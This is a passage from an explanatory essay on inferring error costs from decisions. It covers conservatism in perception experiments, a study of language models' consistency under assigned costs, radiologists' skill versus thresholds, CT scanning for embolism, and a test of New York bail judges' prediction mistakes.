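| Right | After the dots | 0.23 | 0.74 | 1.4 |

The last column is approximate because it combines medians, but the typical participant moved only about a third of the way to the best criterion. Psychologists call this shortfall conservatism. An observer who assumed these people were optimal experts would conclude that they considered one error about 1.5 times as bad as the other, half the ratio in their actual payoffs.

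In other trials the payoffs were equal, but participants were told that one side was three times as likely to have more dots. This time they moved about three quarters of the way to the best threshold for those odds. The cue was right only 66% of the time, or odds of about 2 to 1, because the researchers wanted enough trials in which it was wrong. An observer who used the true frequencies would infer a cost ratio of 1.1 to 1.2, close to the correct value of 1. This is a coincidence, because the participants adjusted too little to the odds they were given, which roughly cancelled the overstatement in those odds.

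More practice and feedback don't seem to remove the problem. In *Priors and payoffs in confidence judgments* (Locke, Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues, 2020), ten people, including three of the authors, judged whether a faint striped pattern tilted left or right. The researchers set the tilt so that each person's d′ was about 1. The chance of a right tilt was 25%, 50% or 75%. A correct answer earned 4 points for a right tilt and 2 for a left, 3 for either, or 2 for a right and 4 for a left. Participants knew the chances and the points, had 700 trials with each combination they faced, and learned after every trial whether they were right.

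Eight of the ten participants moved their criterion too little in response to both payoffs and base rates. Of those eight, five were significantly more conservative about payoffs than about base rates and one was the reverse, but the average difference across the group was not significant. With payoffs of 4 and 2, a person who moves half as far as she should appears to have a cost ratio of √2, or about 1.4, instead of 2. One participant consistently moved the wrong way, so an observer would misjudge which error was more costly to her.

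Other studies mostly find that people have more trouble adjusting to unequal payoffs than to unequal base rates. Maddox's 2002 review of a series of experiments reports nearly optimal criteria when base rates are unequal and suboptimal ones when payoffs are, even if the best criterion is the same in both cases. *Conservatism in a 2AFC Task*, by Ackermann, Pomplun and Landy, is a small exception. Its six subjects were conservative about both but came closer to the optimum for payoffs.

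Conservatism about base rates can also distort inferred costs. In *Sensory and decisional components of endogenous attention are dissociable*, people watched several locations for an event, and a cue marked the most likely one. The analysis assumes optimal decisions and suggests that people treated false alarms as worse than misses at the cued location, and mostly the reverse elsewhere. But the same pattern would appear if they considered the errors equally bad and adjusted too little for the cue. For example, if an event is three times as likely as not, a person with equal costs should report it at a likelihood ratio of 1/3 or more. If she lowers her threshold from 1 only halfway to 1/3 on a log scale, to 0.58, she seems to consider a false alarm 1.7 times as bad as a miss.

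### Why people don't move far enough

One explanation is that people have little to gain by moving their threshold further. In Zheng and colleagues' task, a participant with a d′ of about 1.57 would earn 1.66 points per trial at the best threshold. At the typical observed threshold she would earn 1.62, or 98% as much, and with no adjustment she would earn 94%. This follows from the excess-loss formula, under which an error in the threshold reduces earnings very little near the optimum. Busemeyer and Myung proposed in 1992 that people fine-tune a threshold by hill climbing, making small changes and keeping those that increase earnings. Someone who learns this way would find it hard to notice the last 2%.

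This explanation must be incomplete, because the participants who judged the dots had no feedback to learn from. Ackermann and Landy (2014), in *Suboptimal Decision Criteria Are Predicted by Subjectively Weighted Probabilities and Rewards*, suggest that people instead estimate in advance how much they would gain by leaving the neutral criterion. Their subjects looked for a faint pattern in one of two places, with varying probabilities and rewards. The more steeply a subject's expected gain rose from the neutral criterion, the further the subject tended to move from it.

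If this explanation is right, an observer should adjust the inferred costs away from those implied by the expert's starting criterion, which in these experiments was usually the neutral one. The size of the correction would depend on how steeply the payoff rose, which depends on the expert's sensitivity as well as her costs.

People may also want to be right, regardless of pay. With d′ at 1.57, the criterion that earns the most points gives 73% correct answers and the neutral one gives 78%, so a participant has to make more mistakes to earn more points. Suppose being right is worth as much to her as three extra points. Correct answers are then worth 6 and 4 to her instead of 3 and 1, and her best criterion corresponds to a cost ratio of 1.5, which is close to what the table shows. This would also explain why people do better with unequal base rates, where the same criterion maximises both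 accuracy and pay.

The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from sessions in which base rates and payoffs conflicted. Locke and colleagues made one tilt three times as common and paid twice as much for the other. This put the best-paid criterion at a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and the most accurate one at 3. Three of the ten participants set their criterion past the best-paid one, towards the most accurate one. People who were merely reluctant to move away from neutral would have stopped before reaching the best-paid criterion. However, Locke and colleagues show that a trade-off between pay and accuracy can't explain all their results, because some participants' responses to the two influences together were not the sum of their responses to each alone.

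If this explanation is right, an observer has nothing to correct, because the participant really does consider one error 1.5 times as bad as the other once her wish to be right is included. The observer would be wrong to assume that the participant's costs were just the experimenter's payments.

People might also distort the probabilities, but if they weight them as prospect theory describes, their thresholds should be too extreme, not too cautious. Ackermann and Landy measured these weights by having each subject choose between lotteries with prizes of up to $50. With the parameter values they started from, which were typical of earlier research, a person choosing between prizes in the ratio 3 to 1 is indifferent when the odds against the larger prize are about 4.2 to 1. An observer would infer a cost ratio of 4.2, whereas the participants who judged the dots seemed to have a ratio of 1.5.

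Allowing for each subject's own distortions did not make the criteria look optimal either. But the slope of a subject's distorted gains predicted how far subjects moved their criteria better than the slope of the actual gains did. This result applies only to people whose lottery choices fitted the model. Ackermann and Landy excluded five subjects whose choices did not fit, and another who had calculated the expected winnings, as an optimal expert would.

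Overconfidence would produce the kind of error seen in these experiments. Locke and colleagues discuss a proposal by the psychologist Michael Kubovy that people overestimate their own sensitivity. Suppose a participant should set her criterion where the evidence favours one answer by 3 to 1. If her d′ is 1 but she believes it is 2, she sets the criterion at ln(3)/2, or 0.55, instead of ln(3), or 1.10. The evidence at that point favours the answer by only 1.7 to 1. The observer could correct for this by asking for her probabilities. But overconfidence alone would affect payoffs and base rates equally, and most of the experiments found a difference between them.

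Asking people what they believe may not work either, because payoffs can change their beliefs, or at least what they report. After each judgement, Locke and colleagues also asked participants whether their confidence was high or low. The payoffs gave no evidence about which way the pattern tilted, so they shouldn't have affected confidence. But in the model that fitted best overall, people became more confident in the better-paid answer. Some participants made a different mistake and ignored the base rates, which should have affected their confidence.

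### Would a practised professional do the same?

To apply these results to a doctor, suppose she makes only a fraction φ_b of the ideal adjustment for the base rate and a fraction φ_c of the ideal adjustment for costs. Her threshold t is then

t/(1 − t) = [π/(1 − π)]^(1 − φ_b) × [c/(1 − c)]^(φ_c).

Complete base-rate neglect is the case φ_b = 0 and φ_c = 1. With the values from the dot experiment, roughly φ_b = 3/4 and φ_c = 1/3, a doctor with c = 0.02 whose patients are ill 10% of the time would have a threshold of 14%. She would seem to consider a false negative 6 times as bad as a false positive, instead of 49 times. The same φ_c would turn a calculated tuberculosis threshold of 2.5% into 23%, which is within the 20–50% range that clinicians named. That may be a coincidence, since naming a threshold is a different task from the dot experiment.

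An observer should not use the formula in reverse to correct the cost ratio inferred from a doctor's record. The result depends heavily on φ_c, which varied between people and tasks in the experiments. If a doctor's apparent cost ratio is 9 and she adjusts perfectly for the base rate, a φ_c of one half implies a true ratio of 81, and a φ_c of one third implies 729. The experiments also used only ratios of 2 or 3.

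Professionals may well do better. A participant who learned about the payments only minutes earlier has to override her habit of giving the more likely answer. A doctor has her own costs and has had years to settle on a threshold. Animals rewarded for correct choices can learn very good thresholds. Rats and pigeons maximised their total reward in every condition of de la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues (2025), *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*.

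But a doctor's experience is a poor substitute for those rewards. She may never learn what happened to a patient she sent home, and even with complete records she would see little difference in outcomes between two nearby thresholds. She also probably starts with the threshold her teachers or hospital used, so hill climbing might leave her close to that threshold instead of a neutral one. Professionals seem most likely to under-adjust after a change, such as a new treatment with different harms or a move to a clinic with healthier patients. When abnormal blood cells became rarer in a classification task, medical professionals changed their answers less than novices did. An observer should therefore be more cautious about decisions made soon after a change than about long-established practice.

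### Language models given explicit costs

Researchers can also assign error costs to language models. Yamin and colleagues did this in the October 2026 study that found models changed their probabilities when given the costs. They tested three Gemma 4 models and three Qwen3.5 models on cases from 20 public datasets. In one case, a student has failed every course so far, unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to intervene before a dropout costs 1,000. The model should intervene if it puts the probability of dropping out at 9.1% or more.

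The prompts used five pairs of costs, with ratios from 10:1 to 1:10, and described them in eight ways, including as insurance premiums, bets and bare ratios. They never stated the threshold. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had given in the same answer, and larger models were hardly better. Deciding by coin toss would produce a contradiction half the time.

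Reasoning step by step reduced the rate of these contradictions to 5–8% for three of the larger models, but the rate for the others was still 15–50%. These rates don't show whether the models adjusted too little for the costs, as people do, or simply confused them. An observer would need the models' treatment rates at each probability to find out.

When the models answered directly, giving them the costs changed their probability estimates by 0.16 to 0.24, after allowing for random variation between answers. Suppose a model estimates a student's risk of dropping out at 5% from the evidence alone, raises the estimate to 21% when given the costs, and intervenes. An observer who used the 5% estimate would infer that the model treats a missed dropout as at least 19 times as bad as needless support, though the assigned ratio was 10. The 21% estimate is consistent with the assigned ratio.

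Yamin and colleagues then trained each model on examples that paired its own earlier probabilities with the decisions they implied. When trained to answer directly, every model contradicted itself less often, even on subjects that were not in the training data. The improvement carried over less well to new ways of describing the costs. When the researchers left a whole type of description out of training, such as bets and trading contracts, the models still got 16–43% of those decisions wrong.

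Training the models to write out the calculation worked better for familiar descriptions, where the three most capable models got fewer than 2% of decisions wrong. But on unfamiliar types, three of the six models did worse than they had by reasoning without training. A model's apparent error costs could therefore depend on the wording of the question, even after training.

The training made the models' decisions consistent with their beliefs but did not make those beliefs more accurate, because the examples did not include the true outcomes. An observer would therefore still need to compare a trained model's decisions with its stated probabilities, not with the true risks.

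The researchers also removed one or both costs from half of the cases and replaced them with an irrelevant detail of similar length, such as how many minutes the intervention takes. No decision is justified without both costs. When answering directly, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11–43% of cases. Training raised this to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the others. A model that fails to identify the missing costs may decide anyway, and an observer could then calculate a value of c from its decisions even though nobody had given it one.

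## When doctors decide differently, is it their costs or their skill?

A hospital doctor who decides to treat more patients than her colleague does may be more afraid of missing an illness, or she may be worse at telling who is ill. It is easier to tell these explanations apart in a laboratory, where researchers can assign the costs of errors and measure how well each person sees the evidence.

*Development and validation of a high-resolution T2WI-based radiomic signature* contains a small example of both kinds of difference. Three radiologists used scans to judge whether each of 604 lymph nodes from patients with rectal cancer was malignant. Pathology showed that 306 were.

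| Radiologist | Nodes called malignant | Malignant nodes missed | True positive rate | False positive rate | Sensitivity, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 159 | 194 | 37% | 16% | 0.66 |
| Mid-career | 254 | 137 | 55% | 29% | 0.70 |
| Senior | 135 | 186 | 39% | 5% | 1.37 |

The last column is calculated from the two rates before it.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every criterion a doctor of a given skill could use. A more skilled doctor has a higher curve. The strictest criterion, under which she never calls anything malignant, is at the bottom left of the curve, and the most lenient is at the top right.

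The junior and mid-career radiologists have nearly the same d′, so they are on almost the same curve. The mid-career radiologist called more nodes malignant than the junior one and missed fewer, as she would if she worried more about missing cancer. The junior radiologist called more nodes malignant than the senior one but still missed more. Relaxing a criterion can only add to the nodes a person calls malignant, so it can't make her miss more, and the junior and senior radiologists must be on different curves.

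The slope of the curve at any point is the likelihood ratio at that criterion, so an optimal expert chooses the point where the slope equals LR*. An observer has to know which curve she is on to infer c from her error rates.

### Why a less skilled doctor may diagnose more

Suppose 10% of patients are ill, and two doctors both consider a false negative 9 times as bad as a false positive. The cost ratio exactly offsets the prior odds of 1 to 9, so both doctors should use the neutral criterion. If they do, the doctor with a d′ of 3 diagnoses 93% of the ill patients and 7% of the healthy ones, while the doctor with a d′ of 2 diagnoses 84% of the ill patients and 16% of the healthy ones.

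| Doctor | Patients diagnosed | Patients with a missed illness | Diagnoses that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 3, cost ratio 9 | 15.3% | 0.7% | 61% |
| d′ = 2, cost ratio 9 | 22.7% | 1.6% | 37% |
| d′ = 3, cost ratio 33 | 22.7% | 0.3% | 43% |

The first two doctors both diagnose anyone whose risk, given what they can see, is at least 10%. The less skilled doctor can't rule out illness as confidently, so more of her healthy patients stay above that threshold. An observer who assumed she also had a d′ of 3 would mistake her for the doctor in the third row and conclude that she considered a false negative 33 times as bad as a false positive.

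The second and third doctors have nearly the same share of correct diagnoses, but the second misses six times as many illnesses.

A less skilled doctor diagnoses more patients than a more skilled one only if she considers false negatives sufficiently worse than false positives. If both doctors considered the two errors equally bad, the one with a d′ of 2 would diagnose 6.2% of patients and the one with a d′ of 3 would diagnose 8.9%, because the less skilled doctor would rarely see evidence strong enough to outweigh the low base rate.

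The distinction also matters for policy. Suppose the hospital made the less skilled doctor diagnose only 15.3% of her patients, the same share as her colleague. She would miss an illness in 2.6% of patients instead of 1.6%, and her expected loss would rise by about 9%. Training her to her colleague's level would cut her expected loss by more than half.

### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

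Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, looked for this difference in 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. Which radiologist reads an X-ray depends largely on when the patient arrives and who is available. Within a given place and time, each radiologist should therefore see about the same share of patients with pneumonia.

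Once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether she had pneumonia, so Chan and colleagues could look for errors only among patients the radiologist had not diagnosed. They counted a case as missed if the patient came back and was diagnosed with pneumonia within 10 days.

Moving patients from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving them from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of miss rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a missed case from 0.2% to 1.8%. Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases, so they can't all be on one ROC curve.

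The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. If two radiologists are equally skilled and one diagnoses pneumonia in two more patients per hundred, between zero and two of those extra patients have it, so she misses between zero and two fewer cases. A radiologist is therefore less skilled than another if she diagnoses more patients and also misses more cases. She is also less skilled if she diagnoses fewer patients and the extra cases she misses outnumber the difference in diagnoses.

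This test leaves many pairs unranked. In the lymph node example, the mid-career radiologist called 119 more nodes malignant than the senior one and missed 49 fewer malignant ones. Two people on the same curve could differ in this way, yet a statistical comparison of their overall accuracy favoured the senior radiologist.

Unmeasured differences between patients are the most obvious threat to the result. A radiologist who got sicker patients would both diagnose more and miss more. Chan and colleagues found that patient characteristics strongly related to missed cases only weakly predicted which radiologist read the X-ray. The remaining imbalance was statistically significant but small. Their main results also held in a subset of hospitals where patients were similar in age across radiologists and closely balanced on other characteristics.

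The 10-day measure is also imperfect, because some patients catch pneumonia after they leave and others recover from a missed case without coming back. But new infections can't easily explain the pattern, because a radiologist who diagnoses more patients with pneumonia leaves fewer undiagnosed patients who could catch it later.

### From miss rates to error costs

Nobody observes the radiologists' false positives, but an observer who knows how common pneumonia is can calculate them. Suppose 5% of patients have pneumonia, and a radiologist diagnoses it in 10% of all patients and misses it in 1%. She must have correctly diagnosed 4% of patients and diagnosed another 6% who didn't have it.

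Even then, the observer can tell only that she considers a false negative between 1.5 and 89 times as bad as a false positive. If diagnosing that 10% is better than leaving them all alone, the ratio is at least 6/4 = 1.5. The ill patients she left alone make up 1% of all patients, and the healthy ones 89%, so if leaving them alone is better than diagnosing them all, the ratio is at most 89. To narrow this range, the observer has to assume a shape for her ROC curve.

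Chan and colleagues do this with a structural model, which describes step by step how each decision is made. Each patient has an underlying severity, and the X-ray gives the radiologist a noisy signal of it. Her skill is the correlation between the signal and the severity. She diagnoses pneumonia when the signal exceeds a cut-off, and she chooses the best cut-off given her skill and costs.

| Estimate | Average | 10th to 90th percentile of radiologists |
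|---|---|---|
| Correlation between signal and severity | 0.85 | 0.76 to 0.93 |
| Cost of a false negative, relative to a false positive | 6.71 | 5.60 to 7.91 |

The average cost ratio corresponds to a c of 0.13. Differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes.

A rough calculation shows how easily an observer could mistake these differences in skill for differences in costs. Suppose that 5% of patients have pneumonia, that severity and signals follow bell curves, and that every radiologist has a cost ratio of 6.71. A radiologist with a correlation of 0.93 would diagnose 9.3% of patients and miss 0.5%. One with a correlation of 0.76 would diagnose 11.5% and miss 1.5%. If the observer assumed both had average skill and looked only at how often they diagnosed, their cost ratios would appear to be 5.2 and 7.5. This gap is about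 as large as the real spread in costs that Chan and colleagues estimate, even though both radiologists have the same cost ratio.

The model assumes that radiologists know how skilled they are. If the radiologist whose correlation is 0.76 believed it was 0.93, she would use her colleague's stricter cut-off. The model would then estimate her cost ratio at about 5.1 instead of 6.7, wrongly attributing the effect of her overconfidence to how she weighs the two kinds of error.

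Skill may also depend partly on values. The more skilled radiologists wrote shorter reports but spent longer on them, which Chan and colleagues take as a sign that effort contributes to skill. A radiologist who cared more about both kinds of error might take more time, and the model would then estimate their skill as higher.

### What later studies add

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* also undermines a common research design. Economists often use the near-random assignment of judges or doctors as a natural experiment, comparing people who happened to get a strict decision maker with those who got a lenient one. The usual version assumes monotonicity, which here means that anyone diagnosed by a radiologist with a low diagnosis rate would also be diagnosed by one with a high rate. Differences in skill break this assumption. Applied to the X-rays, the standard method implies that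 diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes patients more likely to return with it.

*Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to these methods, uses the radiologists as its example of how less skilled decision makers can rank cases differently by mistake. It adds that decision makers may also rank cases differently because they give different weights to several criteria. The guide describes weaker conditions under which the method still works, so the radiologists' results don't invalidate every study of this kind.

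Court decisions show similar signs. Chan and colleagues cite research on bail in which lenient judges' extra releases led to about as much crime as if they had picked those defendants at random. If the judges were equally skilled and differed only in their thresholds, the more lenient ones would release the next safest defendants first.

*Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* (2026) measured skill and criterion separately for six examiners who looked for malignant tumours in a salivary gland. The two least accurate examiners, with d′ of 0.97 and 0.83, were also the most willing to call a tumour malignant. The most accurate had a d′ of 2.52 and a mildly strict criterion.

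This looks like the radiologists' pattern, but skill alone can't explain it if the examiners chose their criteria optimally. The best criterion is ln(LR*)/d′, and LR* depends only on the base rate and the costs. People who agree about both should all be on the same side of neutral, with the less skilled further from it. The two least accurate examiners were on the lenient side and the others on the strict side, so the examiners must have differed in their costs, in their beliefs about the base rate, or in how well they chose a criterion. Six people are too few to show whether any of these differences usually goes with low skill.

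An observer who knows every patient's true condition doesn't need random assignment. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) allows each physician to misread both the patient's background risk and a clinical test. When the two conflict, the physician's decisions show which one she relies on. How accurately she reads each determines her ROC curve, and her position on the curve gives her error costs.

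### Scans for pulmonary embolism

Chan and colleagues assume that each radiologist makes the best use of her own signal. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2016), in *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, instead assume that doctors may give the wrong weights to patients' risk factors. They studied 1.9 million emergency visits from 2000 to 2009 by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. Doctors ordered a chest CT scan, which can reveal a pulmonary embolism, for 3.8% of these patients, and 6.9% of the scans were positive.

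The 10% of doctors who scanned least scanned 1.7% of their patients, while the 10% who scanned most scanned 8.2%. The doctors who scanned more found fewer embolisms per scan. In the model, each doctor orders a scan when she believes the chance of a positive result exceeds her personal threshold. If her threshold is 3% and she judges risk correctly, about 3% of the patients she only just decided to scan should test positive. Abaluck and colleagues used the results of these marginal patients to estimate the thresholds, and adjusted for doctors' errors in weighing the risk factors.

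The average threshold was 5.6%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points between doctors. This threshold is a chance of a positive scan, which differs from the chance of an embolism because scans make errors. On the figures Abaluck and colleagues use, a scan detects 83% of embolisms and wrongly flags 4% of patients without one, so a 5.6% chance of a positive scan means about a 2% chance of an embolism. A doctor with this threshold seems to consider failing to scan a patient with an embolism about 48 times as bad as scanning one without. If scans never gave false positives, the same threshold would imply a ratio of about 14.

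To find wrong weights, Abaluck and colleagues compared how each risk factor affected the decision to scan with how it affected the results.

| Patient group | Scanned: in the group / others | Positive scans: in the group / others |
|---|---|---|
| History of prostate cancer | 3.70% / 3.80% | 10.2% / 6.8% |
| Hospital visit in the past 30 days | 4.65% / 3.77% | 19.8% / 6.6% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 4.66% / 3.60% | 5.2% / 7.4% |
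| Black patients | 3.13% / 3.85% | 8.5% / 6.8% |

Doctors scanned patients with prostate cancer slightly less often than other patients, but those scans were more often positive, so doctors seem to have given this history too little weight. They gave too much weight to chronic lung disease, which causes symptoms similar to those of an embolism. After accounting for other risk factors, the model implies that doctors underestimated the chance of a positive scan by about 11 percentage points for patients with a recent hospital stay. Their average error across all patients, ignoring direction, was 2.3 points.

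Abaluck and colleagues can't tell whether the doctors misunderstood these risks or didn't have the patients' histories. A doctor without the history may be making the best decision she can, in which case the observer should judge her by the patient's risk given the information she had.

### Overuse and misdirected scans

Abaluck and colleagues put a dollar value on the outcomes to compare the harm from low thresholds with the harm from wrong weights. They assumed that treating an embolism prevents death in 2.5% of cases, and they valued a life at $1 million because the patients' average age was about 77. Given these assumptions, the $300 cost of a scan, and the costs and risks of treatment, a scan is worthwhile if the chance of a positive result is at least 6.2%. By this standard, 84% of doctors had thresholds that were too low.

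Raising those thresholds to 6.2% would halve the number of scans and produce a net benefit of $8.1 million in the sample. Correcting the weights without changing the thresholds would produce a net benefit of $35.9 million. Doctors would order slightly more scans, testing 4.3% of patients, but positive results would rise from 5,019 to 7,526. When the researchers estimated the weights on half the data and applied them to the other half, the gain was about $28 million, still more than three times the gain from raising the thresholds to end overuse.

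The finding about overuse depends heavily on the assumed costs. If scans gave no false positives, the best threshold would be 1.5%, and only 10% of doctors would be below it. If a life were valued at $500,000, the best threshold would be 14.3%. The wrong weights don't depend on these values, but the size of the loss they cause does. The comparison also omits the harm from thresholds that are too high, because Abaluck and colleagues found that estimates of this harm were too sensitive to assumptions about the most reluctant doctors.

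### Thresholds, skill and beliefs

In the main model, all doctors are equally able to rank patients by risk, apart from the errors in weighting that they share. Chan and colleagues point out this assumption and say that their own use of near-random assignment is a key difference between the two studies. Doctors who scan more and find less per scan may have lower thresholds, but lower skill can produce the same pattern, as the example with a d′ of 2 showed. The radiologists' missed cases helped separate these explanations, but the Medicare records don't show which unscanned patients had an embolism. However, when Abaluck and colleagues re-estimated the model and let the precision of doctors' private information vary, the thresholds remained about as widely spread.

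They also assume that this private information, such as how ill a patient looks, varies in the same way for every kind of patient. Suppose instead that 1% of patients with cancer have a 50% risk, 2% of other patients have a 10% risk, and everyone else has none. A doctor who judges every risk correctly and scans everyone whose risk is above 5% will scan a smaller share of patients with cancer than of other patients, and will find more embolisms per scan among those with cancer. Someone using the model would wrongly conclude that she gives cancer too little weight.

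Missing outcomes would be easier to deal with if decisions were random. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines records in which a decision maker, such as a judge, determines which outcomes are observed and may know more than the records contain. For some loss functions, these data give only a range of answers. A precise answer requires that, among people with the same records, the decision to reveal an outcome be unrelated to what the outcome would be. Emergency doctors would meet this condition only if they ignored every relevant symptom missing from the insurance claims.

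Even perfect data on patients' risk would not separate a doctor's costs from her beliefs. Abaluck and colleagues point out that a doctor who overestimates all her patients' risk by two points makes the same decisions as one whose threshold is two points lower. The same ambiguity exists for any one group of patients. Doctors may scan Black patients less often because they underestimate their risk, or because they treat a missed embolism as less serious when the patient is Black and so require a higher risk before scanning. The scans and their results would be the same either way, so an observer would need other evidence, such as the doctors' own estimates of each patient's risk, to tell which explanation is right.

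## Can records show that no costs would justify the decisions?

Records alone can't separate a doctor's costs from her beliefs, but some records don't fit any threshold. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test for finding such records. It checks whether any costs could make an expert's decisions optimal if she had some private information and accurate beliefs about risk, rather than assuming that she decides optimally and inferring her costs.

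His main example is bail. A judge has to decide whether to detain a defendant until trial, and detention is the right decision if the defendant would otherwise fail to appear in court. A false positive is detaining someone who would have appeared, and a false negative is releasing someone who then fails to appear.

Comparing the judge with a risk algorithm isn't enough to show that she made mistakes. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews such comparisons and finds mixed results. It points out that a judge may notice remorse or a gang tattoo, which the algorithm's data leave out. If she releases someone the algorithm rates as dangerous, she may be using information like this. Rambachan therefore places no limit on how much the judge might have learned in the courtroom.

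### The core inequality

An optimal judge releases only people whose risk, given everything she knows, is at most c. In any group of defendants, then, at most a share c of those she releases will fail to appear. She detains only people whose risk is at least c, so at least a share c of those she detains would have failed to appear. If c is the same for all the groups,

highest failure rate among the released in any group ≤ c ≤ lowest failure rate among the detained in any group.

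Nobody sees whether the detained defendants would have failed to appear, so the observer uses the highest failure rate possible for each group of them. If the riskiest group of released defendants had a higher failure rate than the highest one possible for the safest detained group, no value of c would justify the decisions. Rambachan also proves that if the released group's rate was not higher, some value of c and some private information would make every decision optimal.

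Suppose two judges work in different courthouses and have identical records. Their defendants are alike except that some have missed a court date before.

| Missed a court date before? | Released | Failure rate among the released | Highest possible rate among the detained, courthouse 1 | Highest possible rate among the detained, courthouse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 80% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Yes | 50% | 30% | 70% | 70% |

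The judge in courthouse 1 passes, because 30% is less than 40%. Her c could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.4, which would mean she considers a failure to appear 1.5 to 2.3 times as bad as a needless detention. She detained a fifth of the defendants with clean records and released half of the others, possibly because she was good at spotting the exceptions.

The judge in courthouse 2 fails, because 30% is more than 20%. Suppose she had released ten of the detained defendants with clean records and detained ten of the released defendants who had missed a date. On average, at most two of the first ten would have failed to appear, compared with three of the second ten. The swap would also have reduced needless detentions from at least eight to seven. Both kinds of error would have been rarer, so no error costs can justify her decisions.

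### Random assignment and excluded traits

The limits of 40% and 20% come from comparing each judge with a more lenient colleague. If a courthouse assigns cases at random, all its judges see the same mix of defendants. Suppose the most lenient judge in courthouse 1 released 93% of defendants with clean records, and 9% of the whole group were released and then failed to appear. The 7% who were detained might all have failed to appear, so the group's failure rate if everyone were released is at most 16%. The judge under test released 80% of the group, and a tenth of them, or 8% of the group, failed to appear. So at most another 8% of the group would have failed to appear among the 20% she detained, which is 40% of those she detained.

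In courthouse 2, the most lenient judge releases 97%, and again 9% of the group are released and fail to appear. Even if the remaining 3% would all have failed to appear, the group's failure rate is at most 12%. That leaves at most 4% of the group among the 20% detained, or a fifth of those detained. The calculation doesn't assume that a lenient judge releases everyone a stricter one would, so it also works when judges differ in skill, as the radiologists did.

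Without such a limit, records could never show that no costs would justify a judge's decisions, because the observer could not rule out that everyone the judge detained would have failed to appear if released, and that the judge knew it.

The test also requires the observer to name some traits that affect risk but not costs, such as a missed court date in the example. If a missed date could affect costs too, the observer could compare released and detained defendants only within each row of the table, and the judge in courthouse 2 would pass. Her c would be between 0.1 and 0.2 for defendants with clean records and between 0.3 and 0.7 for the others. She would consider a failure to appear at least 4 times as bad as a needless detention if the defendant had a clean record, but at most 2.3 times as bad if he had missed a date before. Few judges would defend these priorities, but the observer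 can't rule them out from the records alone.

Rambachan suggests three ways to choose the excluded traits. An observer can follow earlier research, exclude traits that shouldn't count under the law or social norms, or try several choices and report how the results change.

### Bail decisions in New York City

Rambachan (2022), in the working paper of the same title, applied the test to arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. The city's rules required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear. Each courtroom's rota largely determined which judge heard a case. The main sample has 569,256 cases and 265 judges, and Rambachan tested the 25 judges who heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each. They released 74% of their defendants, and about 15% of those released failed to appear.

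Dividing defendants by every recorded trait would have produced 134,062 types with about four cases each. Rambachan instead trained a model on defendants whom other judges had released and used it to sort the cases into ten levels of predicted risk. He then looked for violations of the inequality across these levels, under four assumptions about which traits could affect a judge's costs.

| Traits that may affect costs | Judges who fail, testing each separately | Judges who fail, after correcting for 25 tests |
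|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race | 12 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Race and age | 12 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Race and felony charge | 14 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

The correction limits the chance of any false rejection to 5%. Rambachan's conclusion that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes comes from the lowest figure in the last column. That figure covers only the city's busiest judges, who may not be typical of the rest.

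The largest violation for each failing judge always involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest levels of predicted risk. When costs could depend on race and age, it involved Black defendants for three quarters of these judges, although Black defendants were only about half of the caseload. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, add that every judge passes if the test covers only the middle levels. For the median failing judge, they would have to set aside groups making up 24–31% of her cases before any costs could explain the rest. (These details cover all the judges who failed before the correction.)

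Rambachan also estimated how the judges misjudged risk. In courthouse 2, the judge's decisions imply a threshold of at most 0.2 for defendants with clean records and at least 0.3 for defendants who had missed a court date. If her costs are the same for both groups, her beliefs must account for the difference. As odds, these thresholds are at most 0.25 and at least 0.43, so she must perceive the ratio between the two groups' odds of failing to appear as at most 58% of its true size. If the true odds were six times as high for defendants who had missed a date, she would act as if they were at most 3.5 times as high. Wherever the New York data were informative, they showed judges underreacting in this way to the difference between the lowest and highest risk levels.

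### Replacing the judges with an algorithm

If no costs would justify a judge's decisions, it should be possible to improve them without first agreeing on the costs. Rambachan compared the failing judges with an algorithm that detained defendants above a risk threshold, and varied the cost of a needless detention relative to a failure to appear. Since no one knows whether detained defendants would have appeared in court if released, he compared the worst results consistent with the data.

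Replacing these judges with the algorithm in every case improved the results for most of the costs he tried. But when a needless detention was 0.3 to 0.8 times as bad as a failure to appear (a c of 0.23 to 0.44), full replacement either made no improvement or made the results worse, with losses as large as 25% at some costs. In the same range, the algorithm's release rate was closest to the judges' own. This suggests that the judges' thresholds were already about right for those costs, so the algorithm had little to correct in the middle of the risk range, and it lacked whatever the judges had learned in the courtroom.

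Replacing the judges only at the two lowest and two highest risk levels never made the results worse, and for some error costs it improved them by 20%. When judges passed the test, replacing them at every risk level could also make the results worse.

These comparisons assume that the algorithm's decision is final, but judges often override risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. The New York results may also be out of date because the state changed the conditions for setting bail in 2019.

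### Testing too many patients and too few

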